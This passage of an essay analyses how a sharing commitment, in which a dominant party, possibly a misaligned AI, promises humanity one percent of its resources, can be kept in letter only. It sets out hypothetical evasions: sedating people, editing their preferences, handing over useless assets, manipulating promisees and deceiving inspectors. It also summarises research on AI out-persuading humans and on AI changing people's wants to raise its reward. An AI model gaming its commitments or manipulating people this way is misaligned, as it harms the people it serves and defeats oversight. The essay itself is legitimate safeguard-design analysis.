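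The share's small size partly answers the concern about those it excludes. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans with giving humans 0.01 percent and the rest to digital minds that turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently. Because advanced technology could create enormous wealth, they suggest that the second arrangement might be more than 90 percent as good as the first from an ordinary human point of view. Reserving one percent for people alive today and their families leaves 99 percent from which the promisor could provide for everyone else. The promisor might not do so, however, and the excluded minds would have no promise to rely on.

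The welfare floor should also discourage the promisor from creating people to dilute everyone's share, unless it can meet the floor cheaply. Guaranteeing 8 trillion added people the median life of a rich country would otherwise be ruinously expensive.

### Three theories of welfare and how to satisfy them cheaply

The simplest reading of "standard of living" is income, but the cheapest way to supply an income is to pay it where there is nothing to buy. If the drafter instead requires that people's lives go well, the commitment needs an account of what a good life is. Philosophers usually divide such accounts into three groups, based on pleasure, satisfied preferences and objective goods.

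If welfare means pleasure, the cheapest way to keep the promise is to hold people sedated in a storage facility and give them a drug that keeps them happy. Their average mood might well be better than that of the median resident of the richest country.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known objection to this account. The machine would stimulate a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in. He argued that we want to do things as well as experience doing them, and that we want to be a certain kind of person, which someone floating in a tank is not.

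Later experiments complicate his conclusion. Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that their lives so far had taken place inside such a machine. When he told them nothing about the real lives they would go back to, roughly half preferred to stay. Part of the reluctance to plug in may therefore be a preference for the life one already has. If so, a promisor bound by a sharing commitment could put people in the machine before asking them, and then get consent from many who might have refused beforehand.

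If welfare consists of getting what one wants, the promisor can raise it by changing the wants. This is easiest with a newly created being. Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital mind could have preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that there be at least fourteen stars. Some philosophers would count only preferences that a person endorses on reflection, or that come with feelings such as joy and stress, but Shulman and Bostrom think a designer could probably build in the endorsement and the feelings too. With ordinary descendants, the promisor might get a similar result more slowly by selecting embryos for placid temperaments.

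People already alive are harder to redesign, but the promisor may not need to alter their minds directly. It could offer them less and wait for them to want less. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster illustrated adaptive preferences with the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He was describing an unconscious process in which people stop wanting what they cannot have, and he contrasted it with deliberately shaping one's own desires, as a Stoic might.

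The economist Amartya Sen argued that adaptation of this sort makes both satisfaction and reported happiness poor measures of how deprived people are. In one of his examples, a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the worst of the Bengal famine, 48.5 percent of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5 percent of widows did, although widows in that society were generally worse off. Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who worked with Sen, described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water and apparently felt no anger about it until they learned of other possibilities through a government programme. An earlier survey of these women would have found little dissatisfaction.

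A drafter could respond by disregarding any preference that formed because the promisor had narrowed people's options. An enforcer would then have to find out why people want what they want, which is hard, and might also dismiss people who are right about their own lives. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has objected that appeals to adaptive preferences make it too easy to discount disabled people who say they are content. A drafter who disregarded every adapted preference would discount their views along with those of people whose options the promisor had narrowed.

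The third group of theories avoids the problem by listing things that are good for people whatever they feel about them, such as knowledge, achievement, friendship, moral virtue and the appreciation of beauty. The promisor can't satisfy such a list by drugging people, but it can supply a minimal version of each item. For example, it could give everyone a library card, a certificate for completing increasingly difficult puzzles, and a companion assigned to remember their birthday. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship might break down into loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, which a designer could recombine in the most efficient form. They mean this as a way for digital minds to have more and deeper friendships than people can. A promisor trying to save resources could use the same breakdown to work out how little friendship it must provide.

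Nussbaum's list has ten entries, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment. Each is a capability, meaning a real opportunity to do or be something. A person who is fasting may eat as little as one who is starving, but has the opportunity to eat. Promising capabilities protects people who want unusual lives, and it rules out forcing everyone to do everything on the list. But it also lets the promisor save money by making opportunities hard to use, because unused opportunities cost very little. For example, almost nobody would attend the only university if it were a month's journey away, even if everyone could.

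### Combining the three

Each theory rules out some ways of keeping the promise in letter only that another allows, so an obvious fix is to require all three. The promisor would then have to ensure that the promisee enjoys life, has most of what she wants and has the listed goods. The commitment should set a separate minimum for each, because if it added them together, the promisor could make up for a lack of friendship by giving her a stronger drug.

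| Performance | Enough pleasure? | Preferences satisfied? | Listed goods present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent euphoric sedation | Yes | Only for those who wanted it | No |
| Few options and a long wait for people to adapt | Often | Largely | No |
| A minimal version of every listed good, joylessly delivered | No | Rarely | Yes |
| A well-equipped enclosure for people edited to love it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

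The combined floor rules out the first three performances but not the last. People in the enclosure have real friends, learn real mathematics and look forward to each morning. They don't wish to leave or to know who runs the place, because the promisor removed those wishes. Their lives may be good, but many of us would still feel that something had gone badly wrong and would struggle to say which item on the list was missing.

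*If Anyone Builds It* gives a parallel example of a superintelligence that has every human value except a preference for novelty, so it repeats the same best day forever. Yudkowsky and Soares consider that outcome implausible, since anyone skilled enough to instil all the other values could probably prevent it. The omission is more realistic when a promisor only has to satisfy a contract, because the promisor benefits from it. A drafter could add novelty, curiosity and the freedom to leave to the list, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem suggests that whatever is still missing remains at risk.

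The commitment could require that each promisee's life be one she would have accepted given her preferences at signing. This would help, because someone who valued her freedom in 2026 would not have accepted the enclosure, even if she later came to like it. The requirement works well for a few decades but becomes a problem over a few thousand years. Yudkowsky and Soares include an AI that governs people by the values of the 2020s, however constraining those values become, among their examples of caring about humans in the wrong way. Descendants also had no preferences at signing, so the drafter would have to use someone else's for them.

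The combined floor is still a large improvement on a floor based on any one theory. It rules out the easiest ways to keep the promise in letter only. A promisor could still do so by editing billions of minds, but a separate clause can identify and forbid that.

### How a floor becomes a ceiling

A welfare floor can also reduce what promisees receive, if the promisor treats the minimum as all it owes. Suppose the floor is set at the median income of the richest country at signature, and that this is $50,000 a year. The floor would look very generous at signature, because paying it to 8 billion people would cost $400 trillion a year, more than three times the world's present economic output at market exchange rates.

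Suppose that the promisor's income grows to $10 quintillion a year. One percent of that, divided among 8 billion people, is $12.5 million each. The floor is still $50,000, or 0.4 percent of what each person is owed. A promisor that wanted to keep the difference could argue that the floor shows what the parties thought a promisee needed, and that the one percent was only a means of paying for it. The argument has some basis, since American and Canadian courts have read a "moderate" living or livelihood into treaty rights that set no such limit.

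The drafter can answer that argument by stating that the floor is additional to the share and is not evidence of how large the share should be. The words "at signature" are harder to deal with. They are useful because a floor tied to whichever country is richest at the time would fall if the promisor impoverished every country. But a fixed standard becomes outdated. A floor set in 1820 at the median of the richest country would not have guaranteed anaesthetics or antibiotics, so a promisor could have met it in full while keeping both for itself.

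Setting the floor at the higher of the standard at signature and the current standard prevents it from falling, but doesn't make it rise if no independent country is left to set a higher standard. In that case, the drafter could tie the floor to how the promisor's own members live. A human ruling group would find that awkward to evade, though it could keep its official salaries low and hold its wealth in common. A misaligned AI has no members whose lives could serve as a standard, and it may not want anything a person would recognise as comfort.

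## A fraction of what, measured by whom, and when

Once a welfare floor is out of date, promisees depend on the share for anything better. The specimen promises "one percent of its resources" without giving a unit or a date. A drafter might improve it to "one percent of the resources it controls, in each year". The promisor would still decide what to count and which one percent to hand over, and it would naturally choose whatever it needed least.

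### What one percent can consist of

Money is the obvious unit because people can use it to buy what they want, but it only works if there are several sellers. A promisor that owned nearly all the farms and factories could pay the full amount and then raise prices until the payment bought only a week's food. American mining companies once did something similar by paying miners in scrip, a private currency meant to be spent at the company's own store.

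Profit is what remains after costs, so a promisor can reduce it by spending more. OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which cites The Information. One percent of its profits would currently be nothing. The spending may be sensible, since it pays for computing capacity the company needs to grow. But a promisor that always wanted to grow could keep spending forever. An AI that made everything for its own use would have no customers, and so no profit.

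Measuring the share by mass avoids prices and accounts, but most mass is useless to people. The Sun makes up about 99.86 percent of the solar system's mass, so one percent of the total is about seven times the mass of all the planets, moons and asteroids together. A promisor who owed one percent could supply it as a portion of the Sun's core and keep the Earth, which has about 1/3,300 of that mass.

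Energy is a better measure of what a civilisation can do. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the Sun's output at 4 × 10^26 watts and the power humanity now controls at about 12 trillion watts. One percent of the Sun's output, divided among 8 billion people, would give each person about forty times as much power as all of humanity controls today.

Energy still exists after it is used, but it can do less work. A tank of hot water beside a tank of cold water can drive an engine, while two lukewarm tanks with the same total energy cannot. The promisor could therefore use all the sunlight itself and deliver one percent of the waste heat. If it delivered that heat to the Earth, the planet would receive 20 million times as much energy as it now gets from the Sun, which would kill everyone.

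The drafter can promise usable energy instead. Its physical measure is negentropy, the gap between how disordered a system is and how disordered it could become with the same total energy. The two lukewarm tanks together have none. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) treats negentropy as the basic resource that any civilisation uses, whether to compute or to move matter.

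A party with advanced AI may value computation most. A promisor could reserve one percent of its processors for the promisees but allow them to run only programs it approved. It could also place the processors so far away that an answer would take a thousand years to arrive.

Even a valuable and nearby asset can be worth little if someone else holds rights over it. The promisor could transfer a continent to the promisees after granting itself a 999-year lease at a dollar a year. Leases of that length exist in English law. The promisees would own the continent on paper, but they and their descendants could not occupy it until the lease ended, about forty generations later.

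### Galaxies at the edge of reach

A promisor might eventually control far more than one solar system, so a drafter might count galaxies. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies, containing between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, are still within reach of anything leaving Earth today. *A Map of the Universe* gives a figure of about 2 × 10^21 stars. On Ord's range, one percent of the stars would be about 1 billion to 125 billion for each person now alive.

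The number of galaxies within reach is limited because the expansion of space is accelerating. Light leaving Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. That boundary moves inwards by about one light year every year, and about three galaxies a year pass out of reach.

The promisor could hand over the outermost one percent of the galaxies. These 200 million galaxies fill a shell at the edge of the region that, by the geometry of a sphere, is about 55 million light years thick. To reach even the nearest of them, a ship would have to leave now and stay above 99.6 percent of the speed of light. In roughly 50 million years, all of them will be out of reach.

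People could settle galaxies a little over halfway out, which might look like a fairer choice, but Earth would never hear from the settlers after they arrived. Ord points out that nothing sent beyond half the maximum distance can ever return or send back a signal. About seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies lie beyond this halfway point, because a sphere with half the radius has only an eighth of the volume.

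What counts as "reachable" also depends on how fast a civilisation can travel. At a tenth of the speed of light, it can reach only a thousandth of the matter that it could reach at light speed. If the clause counted only galaxies that the promisees could reach, the promisor could shrink the resource base by selling them slow ships.

### Whether it pays to wait

A promisor that delivered late might claim that the delay benefits the promisees. According to Ord, setting out into space a year later loses only about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, and setting out a million years later loses about 0.02 percent. He argues that a wait of this length would be worthwhile if it made the ships slightly faster or the venture slightly safer. The losses become serious only over much longer periods, with about 20 percent lost after a billion years. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies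 of our own group will still be reachable. People who expect to live for another fifty years would care about much shorter delays.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, give a reason to wait much longer. A computer that runs for a long time must sometimes erase information to correct errors. Erasing each bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and it cools as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will approach its final temperature of about 3 × 10^-30 degrees, and the same energy could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits.

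On this argument, a civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would gather resources and then aestivate, or sleep through the summer. Sandberg and colleagues suggest this may be why we see no aliens. A sleeping promisor would keep a promise of one percent of its computation "in each year" while giving almost nothing for over a trillion years.

Bennett and colleagues reply that this assumes a civilisation can get rid of disorder only by releasing it into the radiation of space. Today's universe is full of objects at different temperatures, which can also absorb disorder. One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error at any time, whatever the temperature of the sky, so a civilisation gains nothing by waiting.

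Waiting helps, they argue, only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has run it down to a single temperature. The benefit of waiting would then be large. By their formula, a store of heat a thousand times as hot as the sky allows about 3,200 times as many erasures as the same store when only twice as hot as the sky. They add that it is unclear whether even this incentive would hold in a more realistic model of the universe.

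If they are right, a promisor that still has stars to use as fuel can't use the cold of the distant future to justify withholding the promised resources. It would also have a reason to acquire inert matter, which it could use to trap radiation and extract more work from it. A cloud of cold gas might therefore be worth something to a very patient promisor, while still being worth nothing to the promisees.

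### Ten doublings

If a promise names a fixed amount instead of a fraction, the share it gives away shrinks as the promisor's resources grow. In Forethought's model, the winner controls 10,000 units, so 100 units is one percent. If the winner's resources double ten times, they reach 10,240,000 units, and 100 units is about 0.001 percent. Ten doublings take about 235 years at 3 percent growth a year, but they might take far less time with advanced AI.

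The 100 units are as useful as before, so someone who only wants to live comfortably may not mind having a smaller share. But on that model's logarithmic scale they are worth 2, while one percent of the final total is worth 5. A falling share also matters when people have to defend themselves against the promisor or bid against it for land.

The words "in each year" leave open what the promisor must transfer every year. The table shows some possibilities, assuming that the promisor's resources double every year for ten years and that it makes each transfer at the end of the year. It ignores the small effect of the transfers on growth. Except in the last row, the promisees keep what they receive but cannot invest it.

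| What the promisor owes | Promisees' units after ten years | As a percentage of the promisor's total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units, once | 100 | 0.001% |
| 100 units every year | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 1% of each year's growth | 102,300 | 1.0% |
| 1% of everything it holds, every year | 204,600 | 2.0% |
| 1% ownership from the start, reinvested | 102,400 | 1.0% |

Once growth stopped, taking one percent of everything every year would halve the promisor's holdings in 69 years, so the promisor would surely insist that the clause meant one percent of each year's growth. Under that reading, most of the money arrives late, and someone who died after five years would have seen only 3 percent of it.

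Ownership keeps pace with growth without a yearly dispute over income. A fixed payment could also keep pace if people could invest it at the promisor's rate of return, but they would probably need the promisor's technology to do so. If their investments doubled only every two years, 100 units would become 3,200 after ten years, or 0.03 percent of the total. Owners, however, may have nothing to spend until someone decides to pay them.

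### The Windfall Clause and OpenAI's profit cap

The Windfall Clause measures a firm's profits against gross world product, so its brackets rise with the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues also want anyone to be able to tell easily whether a signatory has paid. Profit is a reasonable choice for that purpose because companies already calculate it and auditors already check it, which is not true of negentropy.

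The rates apply to marginal profits, as in an income tax, so a firm always gains by earning more. But because the rates rise with profits, a firm can owe less by moving profits between years. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a firm that earns $5 trillion owes $488 billion. Of that, $464 billion comes from the 20 percent bracket, which starts at $2.68 trillion. Suppose the firm expects no profit the following year and manages to record half of the $5 trillion then. If gross world product stays the same, the firm remains below the 20 percent bracket in both years and owes only about $45 billion in total. A drafter could apply the brackets to a ten-year average, but the promisees might then have to wait longer for their money.

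In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in and promised everything above its investors' caps to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The nonprofit might have received little if OpenAI did moderately well, but nearly everything if OpenAI came to own much of the world economy. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would reach about 620 times after ten years and a million times after about fifty.

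In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received about 26 percent of it, with a right to more shares if the price rose more than tenfold after fifteen years. Sam Altman had argued that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not if there were many successful companies.

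The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI succeeds on an ordinary scale. Suppose the old caps would have allowed investors and employees to take $1 trillion. If the company ended up worth $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the caps, compared with $312 billion from a 26 percent stake. At $100 trillion, it would have received $99 trillion under the caps, compared with $26 trillion from the stake. The additional rights might narrow that gap, but the nonprofit may still have given up the most in the one scenario that a sharing commitment is meant to cover, where a single company wins.

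At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A share of OpenAI's profits would have paid nothing, because the company was losing money. But the Foundation gave away only about $41 million that year, or 0.025 percent of its holdings. It has since approved $1 billion of grants in eight months, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026).

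An owner's percentage can also shrink. The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. The new investors received about 14 percent, so anyone who had owned 1 percent and bought nothing would have ended up with about 0.86 percent. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public next year, which would probably reduce existing percentages again. Existing owners lose nothing if new investors pay a fair price, because the company then has the investors' cash. But a promisor that controls the company could issue new shares to itself for a dollar.

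### Dividing what nobody has measured

In 1494 Spain and Portugal divided a resource before they knew what it was. Columbus had returned from his first voyage fifteen months earlier, believing he had reached Asia. The Treaty of Tordesillas drew a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde islands and gave Spain the new lands to the west of it and Portugal those to the east. Because it used a line, the treaty covered places that nobody could yet have listed. Part of Brazil turned out to be on Portugal's side, and the silver of Mexico and Peru was on Spain's.

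The line was hard to locate because the treaty did not say which of the islands to measure from or how long a league was, and navigators had no reliable way to find their longitude. Spain and Portugal planned a joint expedition to fix the line but never sent it. When both reached the Moluccas, the spice islands on the other side of the world, each claimed that they lay in its own half. Experts met in 1524 but failed to agree. In 1529 Portugal paid Spain 350,000 ducats to give up its claim, although later measurements put the islands in Portugal's half.

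The people already living in these lands had no say and received no share. The treaty divided the gains between two parties that could have promised to share them, and it included no promise to anyone else.

Anyone dividing up galaxies today would also have to rely on rough estimates. Ord's upper estimate of the number of stars is a hundred times his lower one, and he warns that his limits may not hold if the expansion of space does not keep accelerating. Promising a fraction can avoid the risk that a fixed number of stars turns out to be a tiny share or impossible to deliver.

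### Letting the promisees choose

Under the hundred-lot rule, the promisor divides everything into a hundred lots and the promisees pick one. The rule needs no agreed unit because the promisees can value the lots however they like. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention has a similar rule for mining the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction. An applicant must propose an area large enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value and hand over its data on both. An international authority then chooses one part to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining enterprise.

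The right to choose is worth less to someone who cannot use what they pick. Few developing countries can afford to mine the deep sea, and some of the reserved areas have gone to companies sponsored by Nauru and Tonga but owned by a Canadian firm.

The guarantee of one percent also holds only if the values of the lots add up to the value of the whole. If the promisor puts all the engines in one lot, all the fuel in another and all the spare parts in a third, each lot may be almost worthless alone. A drafter could require every lot to be usable without the others, but someone would have to judge whether each one is.

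The rule can also have a terrible result even when it works as intended. If the promisees care only about the Earth, the promisor could put one percent of the planet in each lot, and the promisees would value every lot at exactly one percent. All 8 billion people would then have to move to an area slightly smaller than Mongolia, while the promisor took the rest of the Earth, which it might hardly need. The drafter should therefore leave the Earth and its sunlight to the people living there before the division starts. A promisor that controlled the solar system would lose only about 0.0003 percent of the mass by giving up the Earth.

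### Baskets and growing shares

The commitment could require one percent of each kind of resource in each region instead of letting the promisees choose. The promisor could then no longer meet the whole commitment with solar plasma or distant galaxies. But it could still choose within each kind, for example by handing over desert if the clause only said "land". The share would also reflect what the promisor owns rather than what people need. If nine-tenths of the promisor's wealth were computers, nine-tenths of the share would be too, and the promisees might have to trade them for food with the only party that had any.

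A fractional claim on every asset would stop the promisor from choosing which assets to share. Forethought imagines the United States giving every citizen an equal fractional claim to the stars it administers, as tradable certificates. But someone who owns one percent of a power station can't separate that share and use it alone. A co-owner of land can often ask a court to divide it, but that raises the question of who draws the boundary.

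Forethought suggests that rival powers could agree to expand in proportion, with each retaliating if the other moves ahead. This works only if they can observe each other's resources, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. The agreement might keep their shares steady while they are roughly equal, but once one has won, the other cannot retaliate.

Another option is to cover only the next twenty years and renegotiate later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth. Forethought warns that if one party has become stronger by the time of renegotiation, the new terms will favor it. A sharing commitment could reduce this danger by keeping the old terms in force until the promisees agree to new ones.

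Putting these repairs together gives a longer clause:

> The promisor shall leave the Earth and its sunlight to the promisees. It shall also hold for them one percent of everything else it controls, of every kind and in every region, free of any claim of its own. It shall invest their property as productively as its own and pay out as much of each year's growth as they ask for.

The promisees now decide when to take their money, so the promisor can't keep it forever by reinvesting. Limiting withdrawals to the year's growth prevents one generation from spending what later ones would need, but nobody can withdraw anything in a year without growth.

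Someone still has to count what the promisor controls. WPXI's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* reports that OpenAI had not publicly disclosed how much money it was making when it filed confidentially to sell shares in June 2026. A promisor spread across galaxies would be far harder to audit, since news from a billion light years away is at least a billion years old. The clause could presume that the promisor controls everything within its reach unless the promisor proves otherwise, so that missing records count against it. This would not help against forged records. To detect those, the promisees would need inspectors whom the promisor could not deceive or replace.

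## Autonomy and protection from manipulation

Inspectors are only some of the people a promisor might want to mislead. The investment clause lets the promisees decide how much of each year's growth to withdraw, so the promisor keeps more under its own management whenever they ask for less. It could save a great deal by influencing what they ask for. A drafter might therefore add:

> The promisees shall run their own affairs and shall not be manipulated.

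The promisor can comply with the first half by writing the options itself. It could give the promisees an elected parliament and let that parliament choose freely among ten budgets that the promisor wrote. Beijing proposed something similar for Hong Kong in 2014. All eligible voters could have chosen the city's leader, but only from two or three candidates, each backed by more than half of a nominating committee. Critics objected that Beijing's allies would dominate the committee, and Hong Kong's legislature rejected the plan the following year.

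The promisor could also leave recipients' options open but supply the advice they use to choose. The Pangkor Treaty of 1874 recognised a sultan in Perak, now part of Malaysia, but required him to accept a British official called a Resident. The sultan had to ask for and follow the Resident's advice on everything except Malay religion and custom. An AI adviser could have similar control without a treaty if its advice was so useful that nobody ever declined it.

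The second half of the clause does not specify who must refrain from manipulating. If it binds only the promisor, the promisor could pay an advertising firm to manipulate the promisees. If it covers manipulation by anyone, the promisor would have to protect the promisees even from salespeople and spouses, which would give it an excuse to watch everyone. Applying the ban to "the promisor and anyone acting for it" avoids both problems.

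The word "manipulated" is harder to fix, because a promisor that can predict people well might influence them in ways that no definition covers. It could affect an election by choosing which week a shipment arrives, or shape a future leader's views by choosing her roommate at school.

### Four parts of a definition

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews existing definitions and finds that they draw on four ideas: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Suppose the promisor sends every household a magazine of true stories about families whom sudden wealth made miserable, and the readers then withdraw less money. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on which of the four ideas the commitment's definition uses.

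An AI system has an *incentive* to do something if doing it raises the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. If a path runs from the system's actions, through a person's beliefs or wants, to the system's reward, the system has an incentive to influence that person. The magazine fails this test if the promisor benefits from smaller withdrawals. An honest report on investment returns fails it too, because it also affects how much people withdraw.

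The diagram is more useful as a guide to drafting. If an independent trustee held the promisees' property, the promisor would gain nothing from smaller withdrawals, and that path would disappear from the diagram. Removing a reason to manipulate the promisees is probably easier than policing everything the promisor tells them, although the promisor would still have other reasons as long as their votes or complaints could harm its interests.

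Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This distinguishes a systematic pattern from an accident. A promisor that predicts every effect of what it says has no accidental effects on its listeners, unlike ordinary speakers, who have many. Under one definition the paper reviews, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. By that definition, such a promisor would intend every effect of its words that benefits it.

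A drafter could require intent as well as foresight. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) connects intent with the word "purposefully" in the European Union's rules on manipulative techniques. The promisor could then claim that the purpose of the magazine is to entertain, and that it merely knew the magazine would have other effects. If the promisor is a human ruling group, investigators might find memos that contradict this claim, but they might find nothing comparable inside an AI, whose planning may not look like planning to influence people even when that is the result.

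*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they do not. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies a tool for exposing manipulation during conversations with AI, similarly defines manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective hidden from them.

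The easiest way to satisfy a ban on covert influence is to disclose the influence and continue it. The magazine could print on its cover that the publisher hopes readers will withdraw less money, and most readers might soon stop noticing the statement. The promisor could also publish its methods in full in a document too long for anyone to read, such as one of ten million pages. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts that more covertness generally produces more manipulation, but warns against linking the two too closely.

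A clause that bans only *harmful* manipulation would let the promisor steer people for their own good indefinitely. Harm usually involves a comparison, and on one account an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. Readers who have come to prefer simple lives may say that the magazine did them good, and the promisor can cite their testimony. Some influence also helps people while bypassing their judgment. For example, changing the default answer on an organ donor form greatly increases registrations, largely because people tend to leave the default alone.

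Combining the four ideas doesn't solve the problem. If manipulation requires all of them, the promisor can get around the clause by avoiding just one, and the notice on the magazine's cover may be enough to do that. If any one is sufficient, the clause forbids nearly all communication. Carroll and colleagues similarly object to proposals that treat all intentional influence as manipulation, because software that chooses maths exercises to help pupils learn would then count as manipulative.

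Requiring the promisor to tell the truth would help, because outsiders can check many factual claims. But true statements can also manipulate, as when someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane tells him about recent crashes.

### What open argument can already do

A promisor might not need manipulation if it could get its way by arguing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

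The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems were still more persuasive than every human group, moving opinions by about 13 points compared with a chat on an unrelated subject.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
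| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. The AI still led them by 4.1 points. It had been sending 294 words almost instantly. Its lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to the message length and speed of a human debater, about 55 words every minute and a half.

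Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the advantage came from the amount of information. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and 12 with them. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

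These effects mostly faded. When the researchers recontacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI's nor the humans' effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months.

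The participants were volunteers talking to strangers about matters in which they had little at stake, so the study does not show that an AI could persuade people to give up a fortune. But a promisor could repeat the conversation every month for a lifetime. It could also use the same skills to win the promisees' approval of how it carried out the promise, which is an objection to relying on their judgment.

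Most definitions of manipulation exclude arguing for a policy, so the clause would still allow much of this influence. Limiting how much and how fast the promisor may speak would address it more directly, and an inspector could check compliance by counting words. However, the limit would also slow useful teaching. It worked against the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, but a more capable promisor might need only 55 well-chosen words to influence people.

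### Wants that the promisor can change

Over decades, a promisor could change what people want as well as what they believe. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem formally. Its model builds on the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly chooses actions that affect the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores every step.

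The new model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, *R*<sub>θ</sub>, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the rest of the world. The same step can therefore receive different scores depending on which version of the person evaluates it.

In one example, an AI can either show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or do nothing. Bob at first scores seeing them at −100, but the first showing turns him into a believer, who scores each later showing at +100. If the AI maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time of each showing, the total is 0 after two showings and +100 after three, so it converts him.

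A theorem in the paper generalizes the point to a class of cases in which the person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return from the second to the first. If the changed person's long-run average score is higher than any average available without the change, making the change is the best policy over a long enough period. A promisor that owes people satisfaction for thousands of years has time to make up for almost any initial loss from converting them.

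Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue when people's wants may change.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores everything that earlier versions objected to |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early wants or make the later person miserable |
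| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop better, and can still favour unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves the course of their wants unchanged | May allow little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no thought for later steps | Still favours tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
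| Privileged reward | One version of the person, selected as the right one | Somebody has to select it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | May allow only inaction |

Judging by a person's initial preferences also has a problem, though it is less obvious than the others. An earlier proposal for the welfare floor asked what each promisee would have accepted given her preferences at signing, which might seem to remove any reason to change her. In a counterexample that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it once he became one. An AI that served the original Derek would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though the later Derek scored every step at −10.

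The last objective in the table is the most cautious. A policy π is acceptable only if every version of the person expects at least as much reward from it as from inaction:

*EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>inaction</sub>) for every θ

The AI then picks an acceptable policy that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing, because the Bob who dislikes conspiracy theories vetoes everything else.

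The same rule could be far too permissive for a promisor that runs the farms and power stations. If inaction means that people get no food or electricity, every version of every person will prefer almost anything else, including a conversion that comes with food. The drafter would have to define inaction as delivering the full share and otherwise leaving people alone.

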